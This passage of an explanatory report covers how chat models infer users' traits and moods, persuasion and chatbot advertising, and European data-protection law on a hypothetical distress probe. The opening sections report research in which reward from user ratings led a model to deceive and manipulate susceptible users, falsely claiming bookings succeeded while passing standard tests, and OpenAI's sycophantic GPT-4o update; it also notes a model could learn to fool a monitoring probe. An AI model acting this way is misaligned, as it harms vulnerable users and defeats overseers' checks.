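With p at 2%, that is 0.96. Encouraging everyone would earn −0.96. A model that gives each group what it rewards earns 1. The extra 0.04 is small, but only a model that tells the two groups apart can earn it, and training moves the model towards doing so. A company watching its average rating would see a slight improvement. If 2% of a billion users were susceptible to this, 20 million people would be harmed, although nobody knows the true share.

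The obvious remedies helped less than the researchers expected. The model still learned the harmful behaviour when they added ordinary safety examples, even at three quarters of the training data. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for toxicity and flattery often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original, probably because those tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour.

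No real people took part. The descriptions of gullible users were stronger hints than most conversations contain, though Williams and colleagues report that the effect persisted without them. Llama-3-8B is weak by current standards, but the researchers saw the same kind of harm in larger Gemma 2 models. They argue that better training methods would make the harm worse, because its cause is the imperfect rating, not the model.

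The experiment did not involve reading the model's activations. The model's internal representation of the user was enough, so a company could end up with targeted manipulation even if it recorded no scores about its users. Reading the activations might even help detect this manipulation, because an auditor who could sort conversations by how dependent the user appears in the model's representation could check whether the most dependent users were getting different advice.

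A readout could also make things worse if a company used it as the training signal. Users rate very few messages, but a frustration probe would score all of them, so it would be tempting to reward a model for low frustration. But a user who wrongly believes that their flight is booked is not frustrated, so this training would reward the lie, just as the simulated users did. It could also teach the model to produce activations that the probe scores as calm, whatever the user feels. No company is known to have trained a chat model this way.

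### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

About six months after that study, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It added that memory could make the problem worse in some cases. The model had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some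 expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The episode supports one part of Williams and colleagues' argument, that optimising for approval can produce a model that flatters people and still passes the usual checks. It is not evidence of targeting, because the flattery was widespread. That is why users noticed it within days, and a model that flattered only 2% of its users would have attracted much less attention.

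### Whether personal data makes persuasion stronger

The results of two large experiments from 2025 appear to conflict on how much a profile would help a company that wanted to influence people.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. The researchers report this as an 81% increase in the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent afterwards (0.644/0.356 ≈ 1.81). Without the facts, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as people.

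*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Personalising the conversation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims and tended to be less accurate.

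The results conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues' 81% figure compares a personalised AI with people, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 has over people for other reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised and unpersonalised versions of an AI, which isolates the effect of the personal data. The studies also use different units, and a large change in odds can correspond to a small shift on an opinion scale. Salvi and colleagues had far fewer participants, and the uncertainty range for their estimate is 26% to 161%. The larger study is the better guide to how much personalisation adds to political persuasion, and it found that personalisation adds very little.

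Both experiments used facts that participants had supplied. Traits guessed by a probe would be less reliable. If a guess is right 60% of the time and wrong guesses do neither good nor harm, a gain of one percentage point shrinks to 0.6 points. If wrong guesses put people off, the gain could disappear.

These results are reassuring about demographic profiles, but less so about mood. Neither experiment tested whether an AI becomes more persuasive when it knows that someone is lonely, exhausted or desperate at that moment. Changing a political opinion is also different from prompting a late-night purchase or a decision to keep chatting. Timing may matter more than wording for those decisions, because an operator who knew when a person's resistance was low could act then without a better argument.

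### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The ads reached more of Europe in late August (Euronews, *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week*, 2026). By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Advertising gives the company a commercial reason to know what its users want.

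The ads appear on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. In the simplest version, the system uses only current information. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* gives the example of someone who asks for help choosing a mattress and sees an ad based on the question, their rough location and their device. Where personalisation is available and switched on, the system can also use past chats, memory and earlier reactions to ads, so ChatGPT's memory of someone's camera can help select an ad for a lens.

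OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads don't influence answers and that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Ads cannot appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics. OpenAI shows no ads to users who say they are minors or whom it predicts to be minors. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page, adds that users can switch off personalisation, delete their ad data and see why they got a particular ad. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

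Two of these exclusions are narrower than they sound. The rule on sensitive topics limits where ads can appear. A chat about insomnia can't carry an ad, but the help page doesn't say whether that chat can influence which ad appears in a later chat about a recipe. The exclusion of minors depends partly on age prediction, which misses some minors.

The arrangement also doesn't fit neatly into the categories in Monteiro and colleagues' study. Their participants trusted the platform with inferences but distrusted advertisers. In ChatGPT, advertisers don't receive the inferences, but the platform uses them on advertisers' behalf. The study paired each recipient with one purpose, so it can't show whether people would object to this use.

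Meta went further in one respect when it announced in October 2025 that, from 16 December, it would use conversations with its AI assistant to help personalise content and ads on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who talks to the assistant about hiking might then see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to select ads. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, users could adjust their ad preferences but had no setting that excluded their AI chats from ad selection entirely.

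Neither company says that it uses activations to select ads, and text is enough to identify an interest in mattresses or hiking. Neither list of sensitive topics explicitly includes frustration, loneliness or fatigue, though OpenAI's rule on mental health would cover some conversations about them. A chat about travel insurance would involve no sensitive topic, even if the company inferred the user's mood from it.

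OpenAI also says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. This commitment matters as much as any rule about data, because a company that rewards its ad system for clicks repeats the set-up of Williams and colleagues' experiment, with clicks as the rating. The system would do best by finding the users who click most readily, including those who later regret it. OpenAI states on its help page that its system selects ads for "expected relevance and outcomes", but does not define the outcomes.

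### The link that nobody has tested

There is evidence for some of the steps from an activation score to manipulation. Probes can sometimes read a user's traits from a model's activations, and altering the model's representation of the user changes its answers. But no experiment appears to have shown that using an activation score for a real person made an attempt to influence that person more effective.

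Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to three versions of the same chatbot, each trying to persuade them to accept an offer. One version would know nothing about the volunteer, another would have a profile that a language model had written from the volunteer's chats, and the third would have scores for the volunteer's traits and mood, read from a model's activations. If the last two versions did equally well, the activations' only advantage over the text would be lower cost. The researchers would also have to ask volunteers some weeks later whether they were still glad they had accepted. Helping someone find a mattress they like is ordinary selling, while the EU's ban on manipulative AI concerns techniques that distort people's decisions and cause them significant harm.

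## A logged distress score under European data-protection law

A company that offers a chatbot to people in the European Union must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if its servers are elsewhere. The regulation doesn't mention activations or probes, and no court appears to have ruled on either. But the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final word on EU law, has ruled on exam comments, credit scores and pharmacy orders, and some of these rulings closely fit a probe's score.

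Suppose such a company runs a distress probe on every message. Jonas, a user in Hamburg, writes that he has barely slept since his wife left. The probe returns 0.87, and the company stores this score with the date and his account number. Every week it charts the average score across all users to see whether a new version of the model upsets people. A year later, the marketing team finds the scores and starts offering users the paid plan within an hour of a high score. No provider is known to do this.

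### Is the score personal data?

Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The account number makes Jonas identifiable, even if the company doesn't know his surname. The company could still argue that the 0.87 score relates to a calculation inside its model rather than to Jonas.

An older ruling, *YS and Others* (C-141/12, 2014), gives this argument some support. Applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal memos in which officials had assessed their cases. The CJEU held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but the legal analysis was not. People have a right of access partly so that they can check whether data about them is accurate, and an applicant can't check a legal analysis in that way.

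The CJEU took a broader view in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked for his script. According to the CJEU's summary, personal data can include opinions and assessments if they are linked to a person by their "content, purpose or effect". The examiner's comments qualified because they assessed Nowak's performance, were meant to record that assessment, and could affect him (SCL, *CJEU*). It made no difference that they were also information about the examiner.

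Jonas's score is similar to the examiner's comments. It assesses his state of mind, the company keeps it for that reason, and it determines when he gets an offer. The score can be information about both the model and Jonas, just as the comments concerned both the examiner and Nowak. The same reasoning would cover readouts that a company collects only to debug its model, such as the note that Claude represented a user's first language as Russian. This argument relies on an analogy, but it is a strong one. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national regulators, already lists credit scores and other inferred data among the personal data that people can request.

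The company might replace the account numbers with random codes and send the scores to an outside analyst. The CJEU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025) (C-413/23 P) concerned a similar arrangement. After a Spanish bank collapsed, an EU agency collected comments from shareholders and creditors and passed them to a consulting firm with codes in place of names. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the court held that opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, but that whether coded data is personal data for a recipient depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify anyone.

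The scores would remain personal data for the company, because it holds the key to the codes. The company would also have to tell users about the analyst, even though the analyst can't identify Jonas, because the duty to name recipients depends on the sender's position when it collects the data (Clifford Chance, *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB*, 2025).

The weekly average across a million users does not relate to any identifiable person, so it falls outside the GDPR. The GDPR still covers the calculation, because it uses individual scores. An average for a business customer with three employees might reveal too much about each of them to fall outside the GDPR.

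### Are raw activations personal data?

A company might store activations so that it can run new probes on them later. Two studies suggest that it would be a mistake to treat these activations as anonymous, even though they look like meaningless numbers to a person.

In *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations* (2026), Lyu, Cao and colleagues studied systems that split a language model across several machines. These systems send activations between machines instead of the user's text, which many people assume protects privacy. The researchers compared each value in a list of candidates for an attribute with the activations and picked the best match. They used a sliding window to catch words that span several tokens, and corrected for the tendency of activations at a given layer to point in similar directions. On three real-world datasets, the top match was right in up to 99.7%, 98.0%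 and 98.6% of cases.

These are the best results, and choosing from a list is easier than guessing freely. The figures are also far higher than those for demographic probes on real conversations. The attack probably works best when the text mentions the attribute, and Jonas may never state his age. The results therefore show that activations can expose what someone wrote, but they are much weaker evidence about whether activations expose information the person left out.

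Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) went further in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They proved that, under standard assumptions about how developers build and train these models, two different prompts almost never lead to exactly the same activation. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no such pair. They then used this property to recover prompts word for word from the activations at each token. With the tokens before position t already known, the method looks for the token v that satisfies

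h(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, v) = hₜ

Here hₜ is the stored activation at position t, and h(…) is the activation the model computes for a candidate token. Only one token matches the stored activation, so the method can keep it and move to the next position. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most 200 million trials, and a guided search takes fewer. Without the intermediate activations, someone trying every possible prompt would face 100,000²⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

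For a company that has both the model and the activations, the activations are another form of the text. If Jonas's message was personal data, the activations are too, and deleting his account number won't make them anonymous if the message names him. The EDPB reasoned similarly about trained models in its Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. For the company that runs the model, prompt recovery is one of those means.

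The answer is less certain for others. The method needs the model's weights, so an analyst with activations from a closed model couldn't use it, and *EDPS v SRB* suggests that the data might not be personal in the analyst's hands. But anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Llama. It is also unclear how much someone could recover from heavily rounded activations or from a single token. No regulator or court appears to have decided any of these points.

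### A score that lasts milliseconds

Some monitors use a score and immediately discard it. This is still processing, since Article 4(2) covers any operation on personal data, including its use and erasure, and sets no minimum duration. The High Court of England and Wales reached a similar result in 2019 in *Bridges*, a case about police cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. It held that the police had processed the personal data of people who did not match, even though the system deleted that data almost immediately.

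Quick deletion still has legal benefits. It reduces what a leak could expose, makes the processing easier to justify, and leaves no score to reuse later for marketing. If Jonas asked for a copy of his data after the deletion, he would receive no score, but the company would still have to tell him in its privacy notice that it computes one.

### Safety, product quality and marketing

Scoring Jonas's distress is also profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health or behaviour. Profiling is legal, but like all processing it needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The company must have a basis for each purpose, so a basis for computing the score does not cover every later use of it.

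| Use of the score | Most plausible basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Showing Jonas a crisis line | Legitimate interests | The stricter rules on health data |
| Charting weekly averages | Legitimate interests | The chart doesn't need scores stored by account |
| Timing subscription offers | Consent | Few users would knowingly agree |

A company can rely on legitimate interests only if its interest is legitimate, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and the user's interests or rights do not outweigh the company's. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), the CJEU applied these conditions in 2023 to Facebook's practice of combining data about users' activity on and off the platform. It held that users could not reasonably expect an operator to personalise advertising with their data without consent, even though the service was free. It also doubted that "product improvement" could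 justify processing on this scale.

The ruling also limits the use of safety as a justification. Article 6 allows processing that protects someone's vital interests, as in an emergency, but the court held that a commercial social network can't invoke the protection of life in an abstract and preventive way to justify processing in general. By analogy, a chatbot company could probably rely on vital interests to call an ambulance for Jonas, but not to score every user in case one of them is in danger.

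These conclusions apply only by analogy, because Meta's case concerned large amounts of data from other websites, whereas a distress score comes from the conversation itself. A user might expect a chatbot to respond to distress, but it is much harder to argue that Jonas would expect his distress to determine when he sees a sales offer.

The weekly chart should be the easiest use to defend, but the company stores a year of scores by account when comparing versions of the model takes only totals. The principle of data minimisation, which limits data to what is necessary for the purpose, therefore counts against the log even if nobody in marketing ever opens it.

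When marketing does open it, purpose limitation applies. Under Article 5(1)(b), a company must not use data in ways that are incompatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. Article 6(4) lists what to consider:

- the link between the old and the new purpose
- the context in which the company collected the data
- the nature of the data, especially whether it is sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
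- safeguards such as encryption

None of these helps the marketing team much. Measuring how a model performs has little to do with choosing a moment to sell. Jonas wrote in what felt like a private conversation, and the offer reaches him when he may be least able to judge it. Encryption protects the score from outsiders but doesn't stop the company's own sales staff from using it. The company probably needs fresh consent, though no court has applied the test to such a score.

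In *Digi* (C-77/21), a Hungarian internet provider had copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault. The CJEU held in 2022 that this could be compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, but that the provider could not keep the database for longer than the tests required. In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), the court held in 2024 that a social network can't target advertising using all the personal data it has obtained, without limits on time or type of data. Keeping distress scores indefinitely for possible future advertising campaigns would conflict with both rulings.

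If a bank uses the chatbot for customer service, the bank is usually the controller, which decides why and how to process the data, and the chatbot company is its processor, which follows the bank's instructions. But under Article 28(10), a processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. If the chatbot company used the distress scores of the bank's customers to sell its own subscriptions, it would therefore be responsible as a controller, even if its contract with the bank called it a processor.

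### Is distress health data?

Article 9 prohibits processing special category data, which includes data about physical and mental health, unless a listed exception applies. A suicide-risk score almost certainly counts as health data, but a score for ordinary frustration, such as annoyance about a deleted file, should not, because that frustration isn't a medical condition. A distress score lies between the two, and its status depends largely on what the company trained the probe to detect and how it uses the result.

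The CJEU has repeatedly held that data which reveals sensitive information only indirectly is still special category data. *OT* (C-184/20), decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials had to publish their partner's name. The court held that this was special category data because readers could deduce sexual orientation from the two names together. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, it applied the same idea to visits to websites and apps that relate to sensitive subjects.

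Under the Meta ruling, the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A probe's false label can therefore be health data about a healthy person. In the earlier example of a detector that wrongly flags 5% of users, about 97 of every 100 people marked as suicidal were not at risk, but all 100 labels would need the protection of Article 9.

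Two years after *OT*, the court went a little further in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), a dispute between two German pharmacists over sales of non-prescription products on Amazon. It held that a certain degree of probability was enough to link a purchase to the customer's health, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else. The court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had considered the link too uncertain.

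How low that probability can go remains open. If any statistical link were enough, almost everything would be special category data, since even a log of conversation topics would reveal a little about religion or ethnicity. A guess that barely beats chance arguably reveals nothing. But a company that names a column "suicide risk" and acts on it treats the person as someone with a mental health problem, however inaccurate the probe is. Under the UK regulator's guidance, an inference about a sensitive trait is special category data at any level of statistical confidence if the organisation made it deliberately or treats people differently because of it. That seems the most workable rule, since otherwise a company could escape Article 9 by using a worse probe.

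If the distress score is health data, legitimate interests no longer suffice, because Article 9 has no such exception. The exception for vital interests applies only when a person is physically or legally unable to consent, so it doesn't cover Jonas, who can still type. A private company is mainly left with explicit consent, or an EU or national law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The company may therefore need a special law or separate consent from each user to detect crises, even though users would probably accept this use more readily than any other. Regulators haven't settled how chatbots should handle even the health information that users volunteer in ordinary questions.

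Explicit consent would be the only realistic option for the subscription offers. When asking for it, the company would have to say plainly that it infers signs of distress and uses them to choose when to advertise. It would also have to let users refuse and keep using the chatbot, and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

### When software decides

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, permitted by law or based on explicit consent. A decision that uses special category data is allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

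*SCHUFA* (C-634/21) extended this right to calculating a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated probabilities and that banks made the decisions. The CJEU held in 2023 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise, neither company would have been fully responsible, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency could say it had not made the decision.

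By analogy, a chatbot company that sold distress scores to a life insurer would itself be making an automated decision if the insurer generally rejected people with high scores. So would an analytics firm that scored a bank's transcripts with an open model, if the bank followed the firm's scores when setting credit limits.

It is less clear whether an ill-timed offer affects Jonas significantly enough. Under 2018 guidelines endorsed by the EDPB, targeted advertising usually does not have a significant effect, but it can if the profiling is intrusive or the advertising exploits knowledge of people's vulnerabilities. One example in the guidelines is someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing ads for high-interest loans. A subscription offer timed to a night of distress is similar, but the subscription costs less and Jonas may be able to cancel it. The case for a significant effect would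 be stronger if the company raised the price for distressed users, or if Jonas had received such offers for months. Automatically suspending his account would probably be significant enough, especially if he needs it for work, but showing him a crisis line probably would not.

Human approval takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the approval is meaningful. A reviewer who confirms 400 decisions an hour after seeing only a score, such as 0.87, does not meet that test. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and enough information to judge it, which in practice means reading the conversation.

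### What Jonas could find out

Before it starts, the company must tell users the purposes and legal basis of the processing, the recipients and the retention period, normally in its privacy notice. A score that the company generates may also fall under Article 14, which covers data that a company did not collect from the person. In *Másdi* (C-169/23), a case about Covid certificates, the CJEU held in 2024 that this article also covers data that an authority generates itself. If Article 14 applies, the company would also have to state the category of data, for example "estimates of your emotional state". It is an open question whether a court would apply the article to a score based on Jonas's own messages, but the general duty of transparency also supports naming the category.

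A sentence such as "we analyse usage to improve our services" would not be enough. Transparency guidelines from 2018 give a very similar phrase as an example of bad practice, because readers can't tell what data the company uses or how. The company probably doesn't have to mention activations or linear probes by name. It matters more to Jonas that software estimates how upset he is from what he writes.

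Jonas could also demand a copy of his scores under Article 15, as the participants in Dash and colleagues' memory study did with their ChatGPT records. The company would have to make the scores intelligible, so a file with a thousand decimals in a column called "p_dst_v3" would not be enough. The right to move data to another provider is narrower. It covers data that Jonas provided but, according to regulators, not data that a company inferred from it.

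If the score leads to a decision under Article 22, Jonas is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't use it to understand the result. Explaining how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough.

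This suits a probe surprisingly well. Instead of disclosing the weights, the company could delete one sentence of Jonas's message at a time, run the shortened versions through the model and record the new scores:

effect of a sentence = score with the sentence − score without it

If removing the sentence about sleep lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.41, Jonas learns that the sentence mattered and has something to contest. To run this test, the company would need the original message and the same versions of the model and the probe. The method can also mislead when either of two sentences is enough to produce a high score, because removing just one changes little.

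The company could not refuse to explain the probe just by calling it a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim has to submit the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. It is still debated how much of the logic a company has to explain for ordinary profiling that involves no Article 22 decision.

### Correcting a score and stopping its use

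Jonas may object that he was tired that evening, not distressed. The GDPR gives him the right to correct inaccurate data, but it is hard to say what would make his score of 0.87 inaccurate. In *Nowak*, the court held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam script records what a candidate knew on the day, so the candidate can't correct wrong answers afterwards. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 20 December 2017, C-434/16, Nowak* describes this as a limit on correcting data that belongs to a particular time. But a candidate could demand a correction if the examiners had mixed up two scripts.

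Jonas could insist on a correction if the software had attached another user's score to his account. If the probe did return 0.87 for him, the company could reply that its record is accurate. But the company uses the number to describe Jonas's state of mind, and as a description it may well be wrong. The 2018 guidelines on profiling support Jonas, since they apply the right to correction to the score or profile as well as to the data behind it. The company could label the score as disputed, stop using it or delete it. Courts have not yet decided which of these is enough for a probabilistic guess.

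The right to object gives Jonas a simpler way to stop the offers. Under Article 21, he can object to direct marketing at any time without giving a reason, and the company must then stop both the marketing and the related profiling. If he objects to profiling for safety or quality purposes based on legitimate interests, he has to give reasons relating to his situation, and the company can continue if it has compelling grounds. An objection could therefore end the offers but leave a safety score in place. This is settled law, but people can use it only if they know the profiling exists.

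Before launching the probe, the company would almost certainly have to do a data protection impact assessment under Article 35. Regulators use nine warning signs and generally expect an assessment if two are present. This system would have at least four, because it scores people, uses sensitive data, operates on a large scale and uses new technology. The company must describe the processing, justify why it is necessary, assess the risks to users and explain how it will reduce them. A serious assessment of a probe would have to cover error rates on real conversations, differences between languages, and the number of people wrongly flagged. The company need not publish any of this, but regulators can demand it. If a high risk remains, the company has to consult the regulator before launch.

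### Enforcement so far

The closest precedent is a 2022 decision by the Hungarian data protection authority, which fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (roughly €700,000) for using software that estimated callers' emotions from their speech in recorded calls. The bank used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to ring back. It relied on legitimate interests, but the authority found that it had not properly weighed them against customers' rights and had not told callers about the analysis. Jonas's case is nearly the same, except that his score came from activations rather than speech and was used to sell to him, which is arguably less kind than ringing back a dissatisfied customer.

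Regulators have also acted against chatbots, mainly in Italy. The Italian authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform users. OpenAI contested the fine. In 2023, the authority also ordered Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and warned that a chatbot that influences users' moods could increase the risks for emotionally fragile people. In 2025, it fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a legal basis and lacking effective age checks.

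None of these cases involved activations, but they suggest that regulators will focus on whether a company told its users and had a valid legal basis, rather than on how its software produced an inference. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but they first have to learn that a probe exists.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

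In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The package needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and it had not become law by early December 2026.

The governments took almost a year to agree. In June, a minority led by Germany and Poland blocked a compromise, according to *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council adopted its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations between the institutions can't begin until Parliament has a position too. Parliament's political groups were still far apart in October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026),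 and members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules by noyb's count (*Ranking*). The talks in Parliament have since paused because of divisions within the EPP, its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv.

Under the Commission's most far-reaching proposal, data would not have been personal for a company that lacked reasonable means to identify the individual, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains. The Council rejected this change and kept the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The change would have made little difference to Jonas, because the company has his account number. It might have helped an analyst who receives coded scores or activations, although *EDPS v SRB* already gives such an analyst an argument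 that the data is not personal for them.

The dispute over AI matters more for the distress score. In its statement *AI*, noyb, the privacy group Max Schrems founded, attacks an article in the Council of the EU's position on personal data used "in the context of AI". noyb reads the article as automatically giving companies an overriding legitimate interest whenever they train or use an AI product. The Council's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), describes a weaker rule. Under that rule, AI development and deployment "may be regarded" as a legitimate interest where appropriate, unless the person's rights outweigh it, particularly if that person is a child.

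The draft's reassurance appears in a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of a law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) points out that recitals influence how courts interpret a law but aren't binding as its articles are. That piece makes the opposite complaint to noyb's, that the Council moved too many of the Commission's reforms into recitals and regulators' guidance. If noyb is right about the effect, the company could justify safety and quality scores more easily, and might try to present the timing of offers as part of operating an AI system. Jonas could still object to direct marketing. According to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EU's data protection authorities considered a special rule on legitimate interests unnecessary, but wanted clearer rules on the balancing test, objections and transparency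 if lawmakers kept it.

A new exception for special category data would probably not help the company. It covers sensitive data that remains in a training set or model despite efforts to filter it out. The June draft excludes data that an AI system receives during use, and cases where the sensitive data is necessary for the purpose. Jonas's message falls under the first exclusion, and a probe built to detect distress would probably fall under the second. EDRi (2026) nevertheless warns that the exception would weaken the protection of inferred sensitive data, especially in large and opaque systems. That risk is more serious for a model that has memorised such facts about people during training than for a live distress probe.

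According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission wanted to turn the Article 22 right on automated decisions into a list of permitted cases. The first Council compromise removed this change, and EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The June draft keeps a smaller clarification that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would not help the company, because timing a subscription offer is not necessary for any contract with Jonas. Parliament's joint draft report of June also largely preserves existing safeguards for automated decisions and people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

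Other changes in the June draft would affect what Jonas can find out. Small businesses with simple dealings, such as a craftsman with a few clients, would no longer have to give every customer a full privacy notice, but a chatbot company processes far too much data to qualify. Companies could more easily refuse abusive requests for access, such as one that the requester offers to withdraw for money. Jonas's request to see his scores would not be abusive, but a company that wanted to hide them could use the new rule to argue that it was. The draft would also create a single EU list of processing that requires an impact assessment. If the list included inferring emotions from conversations, a company could no longer claim to be unsure whether it needed one.

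The June draft would also change the rules for measurements made on the user's own device, such as Claude Code's frustration flag. A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires consent before software reads information from someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. The draft would allow audience measurement without consent if it produces only anonymous totals and the operator doesn't reuse the data for profiling or personalised advertising. A weekly count of frustrated sessions might qualify, but a flag stored with an account number would not. The consent rule would generally not apply to a probe on the company's server, because the probe works on text the user has already sent.

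### Differences in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it. UK courts may take account of recent CJEU rulings such as *OT* and *SCHUFA* but don't have to follow them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant automated decisions in more situations, if people can obtain information, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on special category data.

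British law also makes crisis detection easier to justify. The 2025 act recognises safeguarding vulnerable people as a legitimate interest that does not require the usual balancing test. In some circumstances, the Data Protection Act 2018 also permits the use of health data without consent to protect children and adults at risk, for example if asking for consent would undermine the protection. A company would still have to show that scoring is necessary, and it could not use either provision to justify selling Jonas a subscription.

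## The EU AI Act and United States law on inferred emotion and user data

European data-protection law covers Jonas's distress score because the score relates to him. The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate rules on emotion recognition, but they probably don't cover a probe that works on typed messages. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so Jonas's rights there would depend on his state and on what the company had promised him.

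### Emotions inferred from text

The AI Act's emotion rules depend on Article 3(39), which defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Under Article 3(34), biometric data is personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of their face. Unlike the GDPR, the Act doesn't require biometric data to be capable of identifying the person.

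The European Commission does not regard the words of a message as biometric data. Under its February 2025 guidelines on banned AI practices, the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education does not cover systems that infer emotions from written text, as the law firm CMS explains. Keystrokes do count as biometric data, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, so a company that measured how fast Jonas typed would be using biometric data. A chat model, however, normally receives only his words.

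This distinction is open to challenge. Writing style is arguably a behavioural characteristic, since software can sometimes recognise authors by it, and a probe may rely on style as well as content. The article containing the workplace ban doesn't mention biometric data, and the Commission took that limit from the definition and a recital. Its guidelines don't bind the courts, so the CJEU could still read the ban more broadly. Until it does, companies will probably assume that a distress score based on text is not emotion recognition.

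### Voice assistants

If Jonas speaks to the assistant, the answer depends on how it processes sound. Some voice assistants transcribe speech and pass only the transcript to the chat model, so a probe on that model gets the same information as if he had typed. Others turn the sound itself into tokens, so the activations can also carry his pitch, pace and trembling. A distress probe on those activations would infer emotion at least partly from his voice, which the guidelines treat as biometric data.

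The company might reply that its probe relies only on the words. It could test this by having actors record the same sentences in a calm and an upset voice:

effect of voice = score for the upset recording − score for the calm recording

The company has a good argument that the emotion rules don't apply if the difference is close to zero across many sentences and speakers, but not if the score rises from 0.40 to 0.85 with the same words.

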